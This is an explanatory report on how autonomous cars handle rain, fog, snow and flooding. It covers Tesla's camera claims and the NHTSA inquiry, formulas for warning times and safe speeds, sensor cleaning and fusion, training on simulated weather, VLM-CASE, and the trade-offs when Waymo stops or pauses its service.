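Tesla says it can prevent some of the degradation. On an April 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked how a car with only cameras would cope with glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. He said Tesla bypasses the usual image processing, which washes out the picture and adds noise, and uses direct photon counts from the sensor instead. He said this would let a car drive almost straight at the sun, and that a car could see in fog as well as people and probably slightly better than average.

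The explanation is plausible for some kinds of glare. Ordinary processing can discard differences between very bright pixels, and a network trained on the raw values could still use those differences. But raw values cannot restore detail in a saturated pixel, or recover a pedestrian's light that fog has scattered before it reaches the lens. Musk's claim about fog is also more modest than his claim about glare, since people crash in fog too.

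Tesla presented data on the method to NHTSA in July 2025, including measurements taken in low visibility. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the company asked the agency to keep the marked information secret, saying its release would cause competitive harm. Outsiders therefore cannot check what may be Tesla's strongest evidence. The July 2026 request covers test results, the software versions that use the method, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

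NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline from 12 August to 23 September for completing eight answers, including those on photon counting, crash data, driver alerts and false braking. No reply from Tesla appears to be public as of early December 2026.

### How much warning a driver needs

NHTSA asks whether drivers get enough time to respond but sets no minimum. A rough minimum follows from the stopping distance. If a driver needs *T* seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation and brake, a car travelling at speed *v* needs a warning at least

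*W* = *T* + *v* / (2*b*)

seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle, where *b* is the deceleration. The table assumes a wet road and a deceleration of 4 m/s². The response times are assumptions: one second suits a driver who is already watching the road and ready to brake, and five seconds one who has to look up and work out what is wrong.

| Driver's response time | Warning needed at 50 km/h | Warning needed at 100 km/h |
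|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.7 s (38 m) | 4.5 s (124 m) |
| 2.5 s | 4.2 s (59 m) | 6.0 s (166 m) |
| 5 s | 6.7 s (94 m) | 8.5 s (235 m) |

An alert immediately before a crash is too late for any of these drivers. The figures do not include the time the monitor needs, so a rule that waits two seconds to confirm an alarm would raise the 6.0 seconds to 8.0. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping generally gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins an emergency stop.

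In fog that hides everything beyond 100 metres, a car travelling at 100 km/h has to alert the driver when it detects the fog. An alert triggered by the sight of a stopped vehicle would come too late, because even the quickest driver in the table needs 124 metres to stop. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond could stop within 100 metres only at 72 km/h or less.

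## Improving perception and limiting where it is used

Once a system detects that its perception has degraded, it can try to recover the lost information or drive in a way that needs less of it. The right remedy depends on the type of failure.

| What goes wrong | What can help | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Water collects on the lens or cover | Cleaning | Rain in the air, poor light |
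| The model misreads a usable picture | Training on bad weather, adaptation during use | Information that never reached the sensor |
| Rain or darkness hides an object from one sensor | A different kind of sensor | Hazards that no sensor on the car can measure |
| No sensor can measure the hazard, such as deep water | Lower speed, operating limits, a safe stop | Lost trips, and the dangers of stopping |

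### Keeping water off the sensor

The air curtain that Sabry and colleagues tested costs less than 100 euros. A blower pushes air through half-inch tubing, and connectors can split the flow among several cameras. A flat nozzle beside each lens turns the air into a sheet that breaks up drops before they settle. In the rain test described earlier, the curtain raised pedestrian detection from 8.3% to 41.6% of frames, still far below the 100% in dry weather.

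The experiment tested only the centre camera, and the design may not extend easily to a whole car. The blower can move 12 cubic metres of air a minute, at up to 338 km/h. At that speed, a half-inch tube carries only about 0.7 cubic metres a minute, and adding cameras to the same tube would leave less air for each one.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Ultrasonic cleaners shake drops off a lens, but Sabry and colleagues put the price at more than 100 euros per camera. Water-repellent sprays wear off, and the heated housings that film crews use can cost thousands of euros each.

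Thermal cameras need less cleaning than some sensors because water absorbs the heat radiation they record instead of bending it across the picture, so a single drop mostly dims the image. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) reports that a thermal camera kept about 90% of its response behind a large drop, roughly 6 millimetres wide. But a continuous film of water a tenth of a millimetre thick would block nearly all the heat radiation, so the study goes too far in concluding that such a camera could work without wipers in any rain.

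### Training on bad weather

Real recordings of bad weather are the most effective training data, but they are expensive to collect and label. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) measured how much of the benefit of real recordings artificial weather can provide. They replayed the same simulated drives in clear and bad weather to get matching pairs of pictures, then trained a network on these pairs to turn a clear picture into a rainy, foggy or dark one. They then applied the network to real, labelled photographs taken in clear weather.

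The table shows how a segmentation model scored on real photographs from ACDC after training on clear photographs plus various additions. The scores are mean IoU out of 100.

| Added training images | Rain | Night | Snow | All, including clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 | 75.09 |
| Simple image effects | 79.51 | 60.61 | 77.79 | 75.86 |
| Simple effects and simulated weather | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 | 76.48 |
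| Real bad weather | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.27 |

In rain, real photographs raised the score by 3.7 points. The full artificial mixture achieved 9% of that gain, while simple effects such as blurring and colour shifts achieved 23% without a simulator. At night, the full mixture achieved 62% of the gain from real photographs, possibly because darkness is easier to imitate than rain. The mixture's biggest improvement over training on clear photographs alone was in clear weather, so its overall score overstates how much it helps in storms.

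A detector trained with unprocessed simulator images scored 29.9 in average precision across all conditions, compared with 32.5 for one trained with simple effects. Adding pictures from one image generator lowered the score to 20.6.

Other teams have had better results. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* cites earlier work in which training on artificial rain clearly improved detection in real rain. For lidar, *WeatherGen* (2025) reports better detection in actual bad weather when generated examples made up only 7.4% of the training data.

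How developers combine artificial and real data also matters. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added artificial fog to up to 270,000 Waymo images, trained detectors on them, then continued training on real fog. With the usual settings, the detectors performed worse than ones trained on real fog alone, apparently because the effects of training on artificial fog persisted. Making each update ten times as large during the training on real fog reversed the result, but the best gain was only 0.012 on a scale from zero to one.

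People had preferred this artificial fog to an established alternative in 93% of comparisons. Images that look realistic to people can therefore still be poor training data.

Varying the fog density reduced the amount of artificial data needed for training. Detectors trained on a mixture of densities did about as well with 75% of the images as detectors trained on a single density did with all of them.

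### Adaptation during use

A model can also keep learning on the road. The pictures it receives there have no labels, so the software needs a substitute for the correct answer, and one common choice is the model's own certainty. If the model gives a probability *p* that a pedestrian is present, its uncertainty is the entropy

*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is highest when *p* is 0.5. After each picture, the software adjusts some of the model's internal values to lower *H*. If a pedestrian in the rain scores 0.6, the adjustment pushes the score towards 1. If the pedestrian scores 0.4, the adjustment pushes it towards 0, and the model becomes more certain of its mistake.

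Such errors can accumulate. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), Qin Wang and colleagues took a segmentation model trained on clear street scenes and ran it through ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images ten times. Without adaptation, the model scored 59.7 in rain. With Tent, which adapts the model by lowering the entropy of its predictions, it scored 60.1 in rain on the first pass but 51.9 on the tenth.

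The paper's own method, CoTTA, scored 62.4 on the first pass and kept the gain. It learns from a slowly changing average of the model's earlier versions, and it randomly resets some weights to their original values to keep the model from drifting too far.

Adapting a model after it has been tested makes a car harder to approve, even when the method works, because the model on the road is no longer the one that engineers tested. Each car in a fleet may also end up with a slightly different model. A more cautious option is to switch between versions or detection thresholds that engineers have already tested for particular weather. There appears to be no public evidence on how either approach performs in cars in service.

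### Adding a different kind of sensor

When rain or fog hides an object from one sensor, another may still detect it. Yazgan and colleagues combined lidar with radar in simulated cars that share their data with up to four others. Their software subtracts the car's own motion from the radar's Doppler readings to find which points are moving. It then strengthens the fused data in those places so that the detector gives moving objects more weight.

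The models were trained only on clear-weather data. The table shows their average precision, out of 100, in light traffic. The last two rows use a different base model from the first three.

| Sensors | Clear | Heavy rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 69.5 | 63.5 | 36.0 |
| Lidar and radar | 72.5 | 72.2 | 63.1 |
| Lidar and radar, with emphasis on motion | 74.8 | 75.2 | 64.9 |
| Camera and lidar | 67.4 | 65.3 | 33.0 |
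| Camera and radar, with emphasis on motion | 64.8 | 63.9 | 65.1 |

The full lidar-and-radar system beat lidar alone by 5 points in clear weather, 12 in heavy rain and 29 in fog. But the simulation did not degrade the radar data, so the real gain in rain is probably smaller. Even with that advantage, the camera-and-radar system did slightly worse in rain than the camera-and-lidar system.

On recordings from real trucks, simply adding radar made detection worse. In fog, average precision fell from 25.8 with lidar alone to 24.5 with both sensors. Adding the emphasis on motion and combining several radar frames raised it to 33.8. These tests covered only cars that at least one lidar or radar point had hit, so a car that both sensors missed completely did not count as an error.

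The emphasis on motion does little to help detect a pedestrian crossing straight in front of the car. Doppler radar measures speed only towards or away from the sensor, so that person produces almost no Doppler shift. The software keeps them in the data but gives them no extra weight.

Sharing data between cars also depends on a fast connection. The full lidar-and-radar system was the most accurate without delays, but it was less accurate than the camera-and-radar system when messages arrived 200 milliseconds late.

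### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Elon Musk has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which sensor to use when their readings conflict.

Adding a sensor can make real software less accurate, although perfect software could ignore the sensor and do at least as well as it did without it. The truck test is good evidence for Musk's side, since adding radar without the right processing lowered accuracy. So is the earlier benchmark result, in which a timing mismatch between sensors hurt a fusion model's performance far more than simulated rain did. Camera-only cars are also cheaper to build, so a company can put more of them on the road and record more storms. Their models can also learn from billions of web photographs, while lidar has no equivalent source of data.

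The best evidence for using several sensors is how much accuracy they preserve when a camera's view degrades. On nuScenes-C, simulated rain reduced the score of the camera-only BEVFormer by 40% and that of RoboFusion, which uses cameras and lidar, by 3%. The comparison is not quite fair because the models differ in more than their sensors and the simulation omits water on the lidar's cover. The crashes in the Tesla investigation are consistent with a benefit from several sensors, but they don't provide a crash rate to compare with other designs.

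For storms, the case for several kinds of sensor is stronger, because developers can improve how software handles disagreements between sensors, but software cannot recover light that never reached the camera. Extra sensors do not solve the problem of flooding, however, as the Waymo that drove into Salado Creek had cameras, lidar and radar.

Engineers could run a fairer test by recording storms with one multi-sensor car, then training one system on all its data and another, with equal effort, on the camera data alone. They could then compare how many pedestrians each system missed within the car's stopping distance. No company appears to have published such a test.

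### A speed that matches the sensors

If perception cannot improve, the car can slow down until it needs less of it. Let *R* be the distance at which the system reliably detects an obstacle, *T* its response time and *b* its deceleration, which is at most the friction coefficient *μ* times gravity, 9.81 m/s². The car can stop in time if

*vT* + *v*² / (2*b*) ≤ *R*

and the highest safe speed is therefore

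*v* = *b* × (√(*T*² + 2*R*/*b*) − *T*)

The table gives this speed assuming a one-second response time. The middle column uses a friction coefficient of 0.4, a simulator's setting for wet roads, and the last column uses 0.25, the more pessimistic value from the earlier stopping-distance example.

| Reliable detection distance | Dry road (0.8) | Wet road (0.4) | Very slippery wet road (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
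| 100 m | 117 km/h | 88 km/h | 71 km/h |
| 60 m | 86 km/h | 65 km/h | 54 km/h |
| 40 m | 66 km/h | 51 km/h | 42 km/h |
| 20 m | 42 km/h | 33 km/h | 28 km/h |

Suppose a car detects pedestrians at 60 metres on a dry day, and a storm cuts this to 40 metres and halves the friction between the tyres and the road. Its safe speed falls from 86 to 51 km/h. If the car slowed only enough to account for the shorter detection range, it would travel at 66 km/h and need about 61 metres to stop on the wet road, 21 metres more than its detection range.

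*R* has to be a distance at which the system detects nearly everyone, not the average distance of first detection. If the software takes another half-second to confirm a detection, the safe speed at 40 metres drops from 51 to 46 km/h.

Slowing down also reduces how much water hits a forward-facing sensor, so *R* may improve. But the formula covers only obstacles already in view, not a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, and it gives no safe speed for water of unknown depth.

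### Wider margins with VLM-CASE

A car can apply this reasoning only if it has estimates of the road's grip and the visibility. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets both from a vision-language model. Every two seconds, the model classifies a picture from the front camera by road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. A fixed table converts these labels into a friction coefficient and a visibility score *o* from 0 to 1. A separate controller updates the steering and braking 20 times a second, within limits based on these two numbers.

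One limit is the smallest safe gap to the car ahead:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*ₗ² / (2*b*ₗ) + (*d*₀ + *τv*)(1 − *o*)^*α*

The formula covers the worst case, in which the car ahead, travelling at *v*ₗ, brakes at *b*ₗ while the automated car keeps accelerating at *a* for its response time *ρ* and then brakes at *b*. The value of *b* depends on the estimated grip. The last term adds distance when visibility is poor, and the constants *d*₀ and *τ* set how much. A second limit treats steering and braking as drawing on the same grip, so the car slows before a slippery bend.

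Yang and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator by having the car ahead brake hard to a stop. A run failed if the automated car left its lane or stopped too close. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded in each condition.

| Controller | Dry day | Heavy rain at night | Snowy road at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| Language model adjusts speed and gap, but no safety limits | 18 | 14 | 9 |
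| Safety limits fixed for a dry road | 18 | 17 | 9 |
| VLM-CASE | 18 | 18 | 18 |

VLM-CASE succeeded in all 54 runs, while the fixed limits succeeded in 82%. Almost all of that difference comes from snow. In rain, the fixed limits failed in only one of 18 runs, which is too small a difference to show that adapting the limits helps there.

The safety guarantee also depends on correct labels. Without special training, the model got all four labels right in 43% of test pictures. Training on 8,448 pictures from CARLA raised this to 98%, but the test pictures came from the same simulator. If the model labeled a wet surface "dry" on a real road, the controller would assume twice the available grip. The model also has no label for a flood, so it would have to classify deep water as a "wet" road.

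Because the model runs on a two-second schedule and takes 1.2 seconds to process a picture, its latest output can be based on a picture up to 3.2 seconds old. At 90 km/h, the car travels 80 metres in that time.

Wider margins also take up road space. At 90 km/h, VLM-CASE increased its average gap from 36 metres on a clear day to 66 metres on an unlit night. If every car were 5 metres long and kept those gaps, a lane would carry about 2,200 cars an hour at the shorter gap and about 1,270 at the longer one.

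### Waymo's preparation for winter

*Creating an all-weather Driver* describes how Waymo extends its system to snow, with a method that could also apply to heavy rain. The company first divides winter into conditions such as light snowfall, slush and ice, and records examples of each. It has driven tens of thousands of miles in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula and upstate New York.

In the second step, Waymo adds the ability to handle these conditions to the same system that drives elsewhere. The models distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road, and the car changes its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Heating elements help keep the sensors clear. Waymo then tests the system on public roads, on closed courses where cars can safely lose traction, and in simulation. Finally, it opens the service with rules about the conditions in which cars may operate.

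The company sensibly tests its cars before it widens their operating limits. In July 2025 it told Boston officials that it had not yet validated driverless operation in snow, according to The Denver Gazette (2025). It tested in lake-effect snow and freezing rain the following winter, Westword reported.

Waymo has not published a pass mark, failure rate or snow limit. If it had driven 50,000 snowy miles without a serious failure, it could conclude from the rule of three only that such failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. When the company opened driverless rides in Denver, which gets about 56 inches (142 centimetres) of snow a year, it did not say whether the cars would drive in snow, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

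In the European Union, weather limits can be legally binding. The same article explains that they are part of the operational design domain (ODD) that regulators approve, and that a car that reaches one must carry out a manoeuvre to minimise the risk.

### When stopping is the danger

That manoeuvre should end in a minimal risk condition, but a stationary car is safe only if its surroundings stay safe. If a large car stops in 10 centimetres of water rising by 1 centimetre a minute, the water will reach the Australian guideline's 40-centimetre limit for large cars after 30 minutes.

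Passengers may have trouble getting advice in the meantime. Barmann reports that the rider whose Waymo pulled over about ten times during the November flood in San Francisco wrote that he could no longer reach the company's support staff. He suspected that too many people were calling at once, much as a surge of requests overwhelmed remote staff during the 2025 blackout.

Waymo has compared a car that stops in worsening weather to a motorcyclist who shelters under an overpass, according to The Next Web. The comparison works for hail but not for floods, because roads often dip under bridges and collect water there. The Atlanta passenger described earlier got stuck under a bridge.

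A car stopped at a junction can block an ambulance or traffic from several directions, as happened during the blackout. Driving on slowly can then be safer than stopping, even with poor perception.

For example, a car could either stop in its lane and wait 30 minutes for help, or drive 200 metres to a car park on higher ground. At 20 km/h, the drive takes 36 seconds. Even if each minute of driving were ten times as dangerous as a minute of blocking the lane, the drive would carry a fifth of the total risk of waiting.

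The car can choose the car park only if it can still perceive the way there, so it should keep track of the nearest safe stopping place throughout the trip and head for it before its perception becomes too poor to get there. A car whose cameras have already failed may have no better option than to stop in its lane. There is less public evidence on such fallbacks for other machines. Where cameras control the traffic lights at a junction, the equivalent might be to switch the lights to a fixed schedule.

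### What a pause in service costs

The surest way to avoid a dangerous stop is to keep the car off the road during storms. In a city with 20 hours of extreme rain a year, pausing service only during those hours would remove about 0.2% of operating time. Pausing for all rain could remove many times that, and people may need rides most when it rains.

A pause does not remove all the risk, because some riders will travel another way. Let *r* be the chance of a serious accident on an automated trip in the storm, *s* the value that a rider loses if the trip is unavailable, and *L* the cost of a serious accident. If a share *f* of riders switch to another vehicle with accident risk *r*ₕ, a pause is worthwhile when

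*r* > *s*/*L* + *f* × *r*ₕ

Suppose a lost trip costs the rider $20, a serious accident costs $10 million, and half of the riders travel anyway, with a two in a million risk of a serious accident. The company should then pause if its own risk is above three in a million.

In a mass emergency, pausing service is worthwhile at a lower risk. When Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 23 November, officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so fewer of the lost trips were important and fewer riders were likely to switch to another car. A stalled robotaxi can also block rescuers, and *L* should include the resulting harm to people outside the car.

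The number *r* is difficult to estimate. By the rule of three, showing that it is below three in a million would take about a million storm trips without a serious accident. No company is likely to have that many in extreme rain, so the decision to keep driving has to rest partly on tests, simulation and judgement.
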